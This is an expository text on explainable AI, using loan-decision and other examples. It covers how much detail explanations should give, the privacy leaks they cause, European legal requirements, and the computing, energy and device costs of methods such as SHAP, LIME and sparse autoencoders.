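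An explanation of the whole model can hide what matters to a few people. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points for a recent bankruptcy, which 2% of applicants have. Compared with the average applicant, those 2% get −19.6 points from this feature and everyone else gets +0.4. The average size of the effect is 0.02 × 19.6 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.78 points, so a chart of average importance would rank bankruptcy below a feature that moves every score by 1 point. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy would learn little about their own score from that chart.

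Stating uncertainty lengthens an explanation because each number becomes a range. For a loan applicant, words may be enough. Saying that two factors counted about equally is more accurate than giving a ranking that changes from run to run. Ranges around the attributions also don't show how uncertain the prediction itself is, so a lender could have a very precise explanation of a prediction that is little better than a guess.

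### Experiments on the amount of detail

An explanation is less complete when it leaves things out, and less sound when it simplifies what it includes. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied completeness and soundness separately in explanations of a music recommendation program, which they gave to 17 people. More complete explanations helped people understand the program and seemed to them more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, participants lost trust in the explanations. They also reported more mental effort, perhaps because they noticed that the explanations didn't match what the program did. Since the 17 participants were spread over four versions, the study is better at suggesting such effects than at measuring them.

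In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest to use. Participants used sets of if-then rules to predict a system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether a change in the input would alter it. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same terms recurred. Added complexity mostly made people slower rather than less accurate. New concepts slowed them more than longer rules did, and repeated terms had little effect. This suggests that a lender who replaces four plain facts with an unfamiliar label such as "stability index" could make a letter shorter but harder to use.

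*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether detail helps people notice that a model is wrong, which neither of the previous experiments did. In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. The models gave the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula. Those who saw a formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large errors than people who did not.

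Those errors involved unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect information overload. If so, a short warning that the apartment is unlike those the model learned from would probably help more than the complete formula. The result doesn't show that transparent models are worse in general. A developer with time to study the formula could notice that it adds a large sum for every bathroom, which they couldn't read from a model whose weights are hidden.

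Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length doesn't make the answer more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), where they showed people answers from language models with explanations. When the wording of the explanations reflected the model's own confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A sentence about uncertainty may therefore help readers more than several sentences of further reasons.

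Showing people additional evidence can carry a similar risk. In the used-car trial by Mishra and colleagues, people caught fewer mistakes when they saw two judgements from the same model agree. None of these experiments identifies a best number of factors, because they measured different things, and an explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them correct it.

### What explanations give away

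Detail in an explanation that helps one reader can harm someone else. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies and describes several attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Membership inference determines whether a person's record was in the training data, which can reveal a diagnosis if the model was trained on patients with one disease. Model inversion recovers some of the data, such as a sensitive attribute that a user did not disclose. Model extraction uses a system's answers to build a copy of the model, which harms its owner and can be a first step towards attacks on people's data.

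Some explanations reveal personal data without any attack. One method explains a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most, so every explanation discloses somebody's record. A counterfactual can do the same if the lender takes it from a real case. For example, "A 52-year-old in your street got this loan with an income of 44" may reveal a neighbour's income to the applicant. Artificial counterfactuals are safer in this respect, but Allana and colleagues report that they can be less plausible and take a different amount of time to generate.

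The loan model shows why several explanations reveal more about a model than a single one does. The refused applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, learns that an income of 44 with the same debt would have been enough, and so would a debt of 8 with the same income. Both points lie exactly on the line between refusal and approval, and two points determine a straight line. Anyone who knows that the rule is linear can therefore work out that the lender approves applicants whose debt is at most 0.5 × income − 12. A linear rule with twenty features would take at least twenty such points to work out, and a neural network many more, but every exact counterfactual narrows down the possibilities.

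This conflicts with Wachter and colleagues' advice to offer several counterfactuals. Allana and colleagues cite a study of images in which systems that gave several explanations leaked more information, and another study in which better attributions leaked more than poor ones. Methods that query a model on altered inputs were comparatively resistant to membership inference because many of those inputs are unrealistic, which is also a reason to doubt that their explanations are faithful to the model.

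Readable models are also vulnerable. In one experiment the review describes, membership inference worked better on decision trees, and on simple models built to imitate a black box, than on the black boxes. How well these attacks work depends on the data, the type of model and how closely the model has memorised its training examples. The studies show what an attacker can do under the conditions tested, but they don't measure how often working lenders have been attacked this way.

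How people get explanations probably matters as much as their content. A single letter to an identified applicant reveals little of the rule, but a public web form that answers unlimited questions could reveal all of it. A lender can also round the income of 44 up to 45. This hides the exact threshold and gives the applicant a small margin, but it also means asking them to earn slightly more than the model required.

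### Who is reading, and how much time they have

Beaudouin and colleagues propose choosing an explanation in three steps. An organisation first describes the context: who will read the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply, and whether people need explanations to operate the system. It then reviews the available technical methods, and finally chooses the form and detail by weighing benefits against costs. For example, if a semi-autonomous car crashes because it did not slow down for a cyclist, investigators need a full record of why, while the driver needed only a timely warning that the car had not recognised the cyclist.

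They list several drawbacks of giving explanations, some of which are easy to overlook. An organisation has to design the explanations, keep records and possibly use a less accurate model. It may also expose trade secrets, help fraudsters or delay a product. Publishing a reason also commits it to treating the next similar case in the same way, which takes away some of its freedom in later decisions but largely benefits applicants.

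On this view, the ideal explanation gives the largest total benefit to society after subtracting all costs. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that many of these quantities are hard to measure and suggest rating them low, medium or high. A total also doesn't show who bears the costs and who benefits. Suppose 1,000 explanations cost a lender 3 each, and 20 applicants use them to correct errors worth 100 each. The costs come to 3,000 and the benefits to 2,000, so by this measure it is better to send no explanations. The 20 applicants would then bear the lender's mistakes without a way to find them. Someone who thinks people have a right to reasons would not accept this result, even if all the figures were correct.

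Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance starts from what people affected by a decision want to know. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO lists six subjects an explanation can cover: the reasons for the decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on the person and society. Each can concern either the particular outcome or the process behind the system.

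The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* gives five factors that affect which subjects an explanation should put first: the sector, the impact, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. A customer refused a loan can use the reasons to change their spending, while a patient, who can't change their genes, may care more about what a diagnosis means and whether the system is reliable. More detail on the wrong subject would help neither. The ICO placed this guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, so organisations should check for changes.

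A lender could apply these ideas by preparing different accounts of the same decision:

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | Suitable detail |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal or apply again | The data used and their dates, the main reasons, a sufficient change, and a contact for human review |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow the recommendation | The main factors, the total of the others, and a warning if the case is unusual |
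| Auditor | Whether the lender treats people lawfully | The rules of the whole system, results by group, and records of individual decisions |
| Developer | What to repair | Every attribution, its spread over several runs, and the values before and after preprocessing |

All four accounts must describe the same model state. If the applicant's letter gives income as the reason for the refusal, but the auditor's file shows that a blacklist caused it, the letter is false, even if its wording suits the applicant.

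Aviation guidance deals more closely with readers who have little time. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to match an explanation's level of detail, which it calls "level of abstraction", to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. A long explanation may improve understanding but takes attention, while a very short one may leave the user unsure what the system is doing. The designer can set a default level, let users adjust it, or have the system adapt it within fixed limits. Users should also be able to ask for more detail.

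EASA expects a novice to need more detail than an experienced user, while the ICO recommends plain, non-technical language for people without expertise. These positions are compatible because one concerns how much to explain and the other how to word it. A new air traffic controller may need more of the reasons behind a suggested route, and a loan applicant needs fewer technical terms, but both could receive several reasons in ordinary words.

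EASA's advice on trust is more doubtful. EASA notes that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while one with little trust may ask for more. That describes what users want, but someone who trusts a system too much most needs information that could reveal an error. Beaudouin and colleagues also note that people may place undue confidence in a system as it becomes more reliable. A designer should therefore not remove warnings merely because a user has stopped reading them.

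When to give an explanation depends on what the user can still do. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers an aircraft's landing gear, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. Information about longer-term strategy can come while the system is acting, and further reasons can follow afterwards. Pilots who have learned in training how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without a message, which EASA calls latent explainability.

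These recommendations are still provisional. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for consultation, which extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

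### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. She wanted to know how the assessment produced that result.

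The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

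This suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation such as "An income of 44 would have been enough". The Court did not say how many such changes a company must list, or how to choose among them. But a company that explains a refusal with a newer model, or a poor approximation of the old one, has not described the procedure it "actually" applied, even if its letter is easy to read.

A company can't refuse such a request simply by claiming that the information would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This lets an authority check details that would be useless to the applicant or too revealing to publish. It also fits the observation by Beaudouin and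 colleagues that source code often adds little to an explanation, although investigators may need it after a serious accident.

Other laws require a different level of detail. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a French rule under which people can ask the government for the parameters behind an algorithmic decision and their weights. For the loan model, the answer would be one line giving weights of 0.5 for income and −1 for debt. For a neural network with millions of weights, a complete list would be accurate but unintelligible, and they conclude that the rule makes it difficult for the government to use such networks without reliable explanation tools. US lenders have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, which is shorter but doesn't tell the applicant how much would have to change.

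Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

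It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as employment and education to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports. One can argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, or that it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Until a court or the legislature settles this, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

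### When to give no explanation

In an emergency, reading an explanation can take time that the user needs to act. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. EASA accepts that users in a time-critical situation may neither need nor benefit from an explanation in real time.

The strength of this argument depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose a system orders an emergency manoeuvre, and obeying a wrong order is as harmful as missing a right one. Reading the explanation first makes the user act too late in 10% of real emergencies, but lets them catch half of the wrong orders. If the system is right 99% of the time, obeying at once fails in 1% of cases, while reading first fails in 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% = 10.4%. If the system is right only 80% of the time, obeying at once fails in 20% of cases and reading first in 18%. The failure rates are equal when the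 system is right about 83% of the time.

One can object that users should not have to obey a system without a reason in an emergency, when a mistake does the most damage. EASA's guidance partly answers this objection. Under it, developers should warn users in good time if the system is operating under unsafe conditions, and train them in how to respond. Such a warning takes a second or two to read and covers what the user most needs to know, which is whether to rely on the system at all, so the full reasons can come later.

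For low-stakes uses, the argument is about cost rather than time. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a smart toaster, which a company might decide not to build if the toaster had to explain why it classified the bread as ready. They also see little benefit in detailed reasons for a television recommendation. These examples are convincing as long as the user can judge the result directly, as anyone can by looking at the toast.

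But an organisation can misjudge which decisions are low-stakes. The ICO gives the example of a system that shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men. A woman who never sees one would hardly notice a loss, and she wouldn't ask for an explanation because she doesn't know a decision was made. Across thousands of people, this pattern affects who applies for these jobs. The ICO therefore says that, even in low-impact settings, organisations should explain the basic reasons behind any system that affects people and who is responsible for it.

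Instead of explaining every decision, such an organisation can publish a short account of how the whole system chooses its audience, test the results for differences between groups, and give people somewhere to complain. This takes far fewer resources than explaining each advertisement and is more likely to reveal the problem, since one person's explanation can't show how the system treats everyone else.

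An explanation left out at the time can still be given later, but only if someone kept the necessary data, such as the system's inputs. EASA asks developers to start recording this data before or when the system begins to operate. A pilot who followed an order that came without a reason can then find out what caused it.

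## What explanations cost to compute

Explaining a decision can take far more computing than making it. The loan model is an exception, because the short formula gives its SHAP values with one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. For a model without such a formula, an explanation method may have to run the model hundreds of thousands of times to explain a single output. An organisation may then have to explain fewer decisions or accept rougher explanations.

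### Subsets and samples

The definition of SHAP uses the model's average output for every subset of known features. Each feature is either known or unknown, so *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. Each average takes one run of the model per background row. The table assumes 100 background rows and a model that takes one millisecond per run.

| Features | Subsets | Time for exact values | Time with KernelSHAP's default |
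|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102 seconds | 102 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours | 209 seconds |
| 39 | about 550 billion | about 1,700 years | 213 seconds |

KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating the SHAP values of any model. It samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to their averages, using weights that would give the exact Shapley values if the sample included every subset. In the SHAP software library, the default sample size is

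2 × features + 2,048

The first term is just enough to cover every subset with one known feature and every subset with one unknown feature. For 39 features, the default is 2,126 subsets. With 100 background rows, that requires 212,600 runs of the model, which take about 213 seconds.

The library's documentation describes this setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, so a user might expect 2,126 runs and a wait of two seconds. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide describes the same default as a number of subsets. Each subset is run with every background row, so the total number of runs is 2,126 multiplied by the number of background rows. Hardware that processes many rows at once can shorten the wait.

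The default covers every subset when there are 11 features or fewer, but only about four in a billion when there are 39. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of a sample depends mainly on its size and on how much the results vary, rather than on the share of subsets it covers. But the default doesn't adjust to that variation, and halving the error takes four times as many runs, or about 14 minutes in this example.

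For larger problems, the documentation suggests replacing the background with a single reference case or a summary computed by clustering. A single case cuts the 212,600 runs to 2,126 but changes the comparison, and Hwang and colleagues found that clustered backgrounds could give stable but different rankings. Since version 0.47.0, the library has kept only the top ten features by default, so with 39 features, at least 29 get a value of zero. A reader could mistake those zeros for evidence that the model doesn't use those features.

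Other programs have different defaults. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows. It computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more than eight. Someone comparing running times therefore needs to know the program and its settings as well as the method.

### A shortcut for trees

Lundberg and colleagues designed TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees. A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds a score. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether an applicant reaches it.

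Suppose one leaf gives 12 points to applicants with income above 35 and debt below 15. Half of the training applicants pass the income test, and 80% of those also pass the debt test. The refused applicant, with income of 40 and debt of 10, passes both. When a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP multiplies the leaf's score by the share of training applicants who passed the test on that feature.

| Known features | Leaf's contribution |
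|---|---|
| Neither | 12 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.8 |
| Income | 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 |
| Debt | 12 × 0.5 = 6 |
| Both | 12 |

Income adds 4.8 points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 5.4. Debt adds 1.2 if it joins first and 2.4 if it joins second, so its share is 1.8. Even if the model has 37 other features, the calculation for this leaf needs only four subsets.

A path with 30 different features would still have more than a billion subsets. TreeSHAP avoids listing them by grouping them by size, since a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on how many features it contains. It keeps one running total per size and updates these totals for each feature on the path. With up to *D* features and about as many sizes, the work per leaf grows with *D*². The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' own values, so each tree can be explained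 separately. For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves each, the total work grows in proportion to

$$T \times L \times D^2$$

One hundred trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6 require 100 × 64 × 6² = 230,400 units of work. One hundred trees with 10,000 leaves each and a depth of 30 require 900 million, about 3,900 times as many. The extra leaves multiply the work by 156 and the extra depth by 25. The true ratio may be smaller, because many paths in a deep tree end well before the maximum depth. Still, a lender choosing between two equally accurate tree models can avoid a lot of computing by using the shallower one.

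The version of TreeSHAP in this example treats the shares of training applicants at each split as a description of the data. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fast algorithm can compute exact observational SHAP values for every description of this kind, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. TreeSHAP is fast, so its results must sometimes differ from those values, and the paper includes an example. Another version, which fills in unknown features from background rows, gives exact interventional values, but its running time also grows with the number of rows.

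### Which models have a shortcut

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The time needed to go through all 2ⁿ subsets eventually exceeds any such power. Researchers show that SHAP is intractable for a type of model by proving that a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values would also give fast solutions to problems that most experts believe have none, such as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle.

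Van den Broeck and colleagues first assume that the features are independent. They prove that computing SHAP values is then about as hard as computing the model's average output. Their method groups subsets by size, as TreeSHAP does, but it works for any model whose average is easy to compute. For features with only two values each, it uses the equation

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n E_z$$

Here *v_k* is the sum of the model's average outputs over all subsets with *k* known features. *E_z* is the model's average output after changing the data so that each feature's probability of having the applicant's value goes from *p* to (*p* + *z*)/(1 + *z*).

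An example is the model that awards 6 points only to applicants with both a steady job and a guarantor. Suppose half of all people have each, independently. For an applicant with both, the average is 1.5 with no feature known, 3 with either one known, and 6 with both known. The totals for zero, one and two known features are therefore 1.5, 6 and 6, which add up to 13.5. Setting *z* to 1 raises each probability from 0.5 to 0.75, so the new average is 6 × 0.75² = 3.375, and 2² × 3.375 is also 13.5. Repeating this with other values of *z* gives enough equations to find each total. For 39 features, about 80 averages per feature replace the 550 billion subsets.

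This works for linear regression, decision trees and models that add up the outputs of many trees. It does not help with logistic regression, because the model's average output is intractable to compute. The average of a linear score is the score of an average applicant, but logistic regression converts the score into a probability nonlinearly. If half of all applicants have a score of 0 and half a score of 4, their probabilities are 50% and 98%, with an average of 74%. An applicant with the average score of 2 has a probability of 88%. The average probability depends on how often each possible score occurs, and the number of possible scores can double with every feature. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the log odds, which are linear in the features.

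Real features are rarely independent, and dependence makes the observational approach much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it is intractable even for a model that outputs a single feature, if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which one variable influences all the others. It is also intractable when the data are an ordinary table of past cases. One pass through the table is enough to compute the model's overall average, but SHAP needs a separate average for each subset of known features, taken over the rows that match the applicant on those features.

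The other variants of SHAP can be much easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the observational approach, the interventional approach and baseline SHAP, which fills in unknown features from a single reference case.

| Model | Interventional or baseline SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Tractable | Tractable with independent features, intractable with a table of data |
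| Trees that vote on a class | Intractable | Intractable |
| Neural networks of the types studied | Intractable | Intractable |

For the first group, the interventional and baseline variants remain tractable even when the data are modeled with a hidden Markov model, which links features through an unobserved state and so can represent some dependence between them. TreeSHAP handles only tabular data, so this result extends exact explanations to more kinds of data. It also means that, for tree models that add up scores, the approach Chen and colleagues recommended for loan applicants is the one that takes less computation.

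Voting makes trees harder to explain because the result depends on all of them. In their proof, Marzouk and colleagues turn each clause of a logic puzzle into a tree that votes yes if the clause holds. For *m* clauses, they add *m* − 1 trees that always vote no, so yes wins only if every clause holds. Checking whether a certain feature has a positive SHAP value is then a way to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. SHAP values are tractable to compute for a forest that averages its trees' probabilities, so a developer can sometimes avoid the difficulty by replacing voting with averaging.

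These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. They don't show that a particular model with 12 features is slow to explain, or that every approximation is poor. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies approximation for models written as lists of alternative rules, such as "approve if the applicant has a steady job, or has a guarantor". Overlap between the rules makes this difficult. If 60% of people have a steady job and 30% have a guarantor, independently, adding the shares gives 90%, but only 72% have at least one. Rewriting the second rule as "has a guarantor but no steady job" removes the overlap, and the shares of 60% and 12% add up to the correct 72%.

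Arenas and colleagues give a fast exact algorithm for models that have no such overlap and whose "and" conditions combine parts with no features in common, provided the features are independent. Researchers have since used it on small binary neural networks after converting them to this form, although the conversion can take a lot of computation. For overlapping rules, Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast randomized method can guarantee a small percentage error, and no fast method can always tell which of two features has the higher SHAP value.

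A guarantee in absolute terms is still possible. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, one can add features in random order, fill in the rest from a random background row, and record how much the output changes when the feature of interest joins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the average of these changes is within ε of the true interventional value with probability at least 1 − δ after

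$$\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

draws. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, this is about 3,000 draws, and for 0.01 it is about 74,000. Each draw takes two runs of the model. Ranking two nearly equal features requires an even smaller error, so a lender that has to name a single main reason may need far more computing than one that sends a rough list.

### Cheaper methods and what they give up

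*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) separates methods that only query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, from methods that use its internal gradients. For a neural network, gradient methods usually need much less computation, because one forward pass gives the output and one backward pass gives the derivative for every input at once. Changing the 150,528 input numbers of a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph one at a time would take as many additional runs. But a plain gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from a baseline to the input, which takes perhaps 50 forward and backward passes.

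LIME runs the model once per altered copy, so 1,000 copies take about a second if each run takes a millisecond. Adding features doesn't automatically increase the number of copies, but a line fitted to many features needs more copies to be stable. Using more copies can't make a straight line fit a curved model.

The computing time for a counterfactual search depends on how many features may change together. With 39 features and ten alternative values for each, trying every change to a single feature takes 390 runs of the model. There are 741 pairs of features, each with 100 combinations, so trying every pair takes another 74,100 runs. Trying every group of three takes more than nine million. A search can save time by following gradients or stopping at the first success, but it may then miss a smaller change. Checking a proposed counterfactual takes only one run, so a faster search can still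 give a correct answer, even if it isn't the best one.

A trained explainer moves most of the cost to a set-up stage. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second neural network to estimate SHAP values directly. It doesn't need exact values to learn from. Training draws many inputs and random subsets *S*, and adjusts the explainer to make this error small on average:

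$$\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

*v(S)* is again the model's average output given the features in *S*. The attributions of those features should add up to the change in output from providing them. After training, one pass through the explainer gives all the attributions.

Suppose that training an explainer takes 50 million runs of the lender's model, about as many as 235 KernelSHAP explanations at 212,600 runs each. A lender with 20 refusals a month would waste computing by training an explainer every month, while one with 20,000 would save a lot of it. The lender must retrain the explainer whenever the model changes. The explainer's estimates may also be worst for unusual applicants, who were rare in training, so it makes sense to check a sample of those estimates against a slower method.

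The table compares these options for a neural network with 39 features.

| Method | Work for one explanation | Needed beforehand | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 55 trillion runs | 100 background rows | Nothing, for that background |
| KernelSHAP, default | 212,600 runs | 100 background rows | Precision, and all but ten features |
| LIME | 1,000 runs | A way to alter inputs | Curves and jumps in the model |
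| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Access to the network | Effects of larger changes |
| Integrated Gradients | About 50 of each | Access and a baseline | The model's behaviour off that path |
| Counterfactual, at most two changes | Up to 74,490 runs | A list of possible values | Solutions that need three changes |
| FastSHAP | One pass through the explainer | Training, repeated for each new model | Accuracy, especially on unusual inputs |

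### Measured time and energy

Published comparisons can seem to contradict each other because "SHAP" covers several algorithms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as needing more computation than TreeSHAP, since LIME has to sample data and fit a new linear model each time. In the simulations by Ragodos and colleagues, however, a SHAP explanation took about 30 to 90 seconds on average and a LIME explanation about 0.1 seconds. Both comparisons can be right, because LIME's 1,000 runs take more computation than TreeSHAP's single pass through a shallow forest but far less than the 212,600 runs that KernelSHAP might need.

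Running time gives a rough idea of energy use. A computer that draws 100 watts would use about 6 watt-hours in the 213 seconds of the KernelSHAP example. It would use about 6 megawatt-hours for a million such explanations, and about 28 watt-hours for a million decisions without explanations.

Measurements on real systems are harder to interpret. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025) repeated experiments on a system that uses a language model to explain recommendations. The study's training and generation runs emitted an estimated 35.84 kg of CO₂-equivalent in total. The study compares this with 31.22 tonnes for training the language model Llama-2-7B, about 870 times as much. The 35.84 kg covers experiments rather than a service with millions of users, so it does not give the emissions of a single explanation.

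The estimate is also partly an assumption, because some runs used only a slice of a graphics processor. The researchers did not know how much power a slice draws, so they assumed the full processor's 400 watts. If a slice drew a quarter of that, the estimate for those runs would be four times too high. These runs also processed one example at a time, which made them slower and less efficient.

Many researchers estimate energy use with software such as CodeCarbon. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compared such estimates with readings from external meters. The tools captured the rough level of consumption but made significant errors, which tended to grow with the complexity of the model. They can probably show that one explanation method uses a hundred times as much energy as another, but to confirm a difference of a few per cent, a company would need to measure its own computers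 with a meter.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the computing and storage needed to explain a language model's internal activity comes before the first explanation. Researchers have to run the model on a large amount of text, store its activity and train an autoencoder for each part of the network they want to study. If the activity at one point consists of 3,500 two-byte numbers per token, eight billion tokens produce 56 terabytes of data, and 100 points produce 5.6 petabytes.

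Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2024 that building it took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of stored model activity. The autoencoders have hundreds of billions of parameters in total, far more than the models they describe. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models.

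Other researchers can use these collections without repeating the training. Reading one part of the network then takes little computation. Turning 2,300 numbers into 16,000 features takes about 37 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly two billion to run a two-billion-parameter model. Reading 50 parts at once would nearly double the work. People also have to name the features and test whether they affect the output, and a new or heavily quantized model may need new autoencoders.

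### A million dollars a day

Even a small cost per explanation adds up if a company explains every prediction. In the card-company case from Martens and colleagues, explaining all 100 million daily transactions at $0.01 each costs $1 million a day.

The case is invented, but one cent is a plausible price for an explanation from a slow method. An explanation that takes 213 seconds costs about that much on a computer priced at 17 cents an hour. The company would need about 246,000 such computers running around the clock. With a shallow tree model or a trained explainer that takes one millisecond per explanation, it would need only two computers and spend about $5 a day, plus the cost of any training.

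The company could also keep the slow method and explain only the transactions it flags. If it flags one in a thousand, it needs 100,000 explanations a day, which cost $1,000. This also spares the other customers a message they did not want, which a faster method alone would not do.

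## Explaining on small devices and under time limits

A sensor, network gateway, vehicle or phone may run a model easily and still be unable to explain it, because one explanation can take a thousand runs of the model, or more memory than a prediction does. A card company can rent more computing, but these devices are limited to their own processor, memory and battery, and their connection may be slow or fail.

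### Memory, power, bandwidth and time

The smallest of these devices use a microcontroller, a low-power chip with a simple processor and built-in memory. A high-performance example in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) has 512 KB of working memory and 2 MB of storage, less than the size of many phone photos.

Intermediate results take up most of the working memory a model needs. In *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), an image model needed 759 KB, of which 698 KB held intermediate results. A device that only makes predictions can overwrite a layer's results once no later layer needs them. A gradient explanation uses them again on the way back through the network, so the device has to keep them or recompute them.

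The same study cites a time of about 1.1 seconds per prediction for MCUNet, an image network designed for microcontrollers. At that speed, a LIME explanation with 1,000 altered copies takes about 18 minutes and drains the battery. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) defines the energy for a prediction as its duration multiplied by the average power. If the chip draws 0.2 watts, a prediction uses 0.22 joules and the explanation uses 220. A battery holding 10,000 joules, roughly the energy in an AA cell, would last for about 45,000 predictions or 45 explanations.

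Sending the input elsewhere takes bandwidth. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is about 150,000 bytes and takes four minutes to send over a low-power radio link at 5 kilobits per second. A list of 39 numbers takes a quarter of a second.

Explanations can take too long even on powerful hardware. In *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a model for controlling a mobile network had to finish within 10 milliseconds, and a prediction on a graphics processor took 5. The study's own explanation method added 2.8 milliseconds, which kept the total within the limit. SHAP would have added an estimated 15 milliseconds even with only 16 samples, which is far too few for a precise result.

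Some small devices have enough spare processing capacity to explain their predictions. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) used a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card, to predict temperatures in refrigerated transport. It ran SHAP only after predicting that the goods would get too warm. Average processor use was 2.42% in cycles with SHAP and 1.89% in cycles without it. Prediction and explanation took over 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a temperature that changes over minutes. Memory use was measured before SHAP ran, so the readings do not show how much memory SHAP needed.

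### Explaining an intrusion detector

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) measured how much explanations add to the work of an intrusion detector, a program that classifies network traffic as harmless or as an attack. The data came from a test network of 105 connected devices under 33 kinds of attack, with 39 features per record. Tolay trained three models on the same five million records: a decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees, and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of 300 trees. On a test set with equal numbers of harmless records and attacks, each model caught about 97% of the attacks.

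| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among harmless records | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Predicting 5,000 records | 0.0004 s | 0.025 s | 0.004 s |
| Explaining 5,000 records with TreeSHAP | 5.6 s | 700.8 s | 1.47 s |
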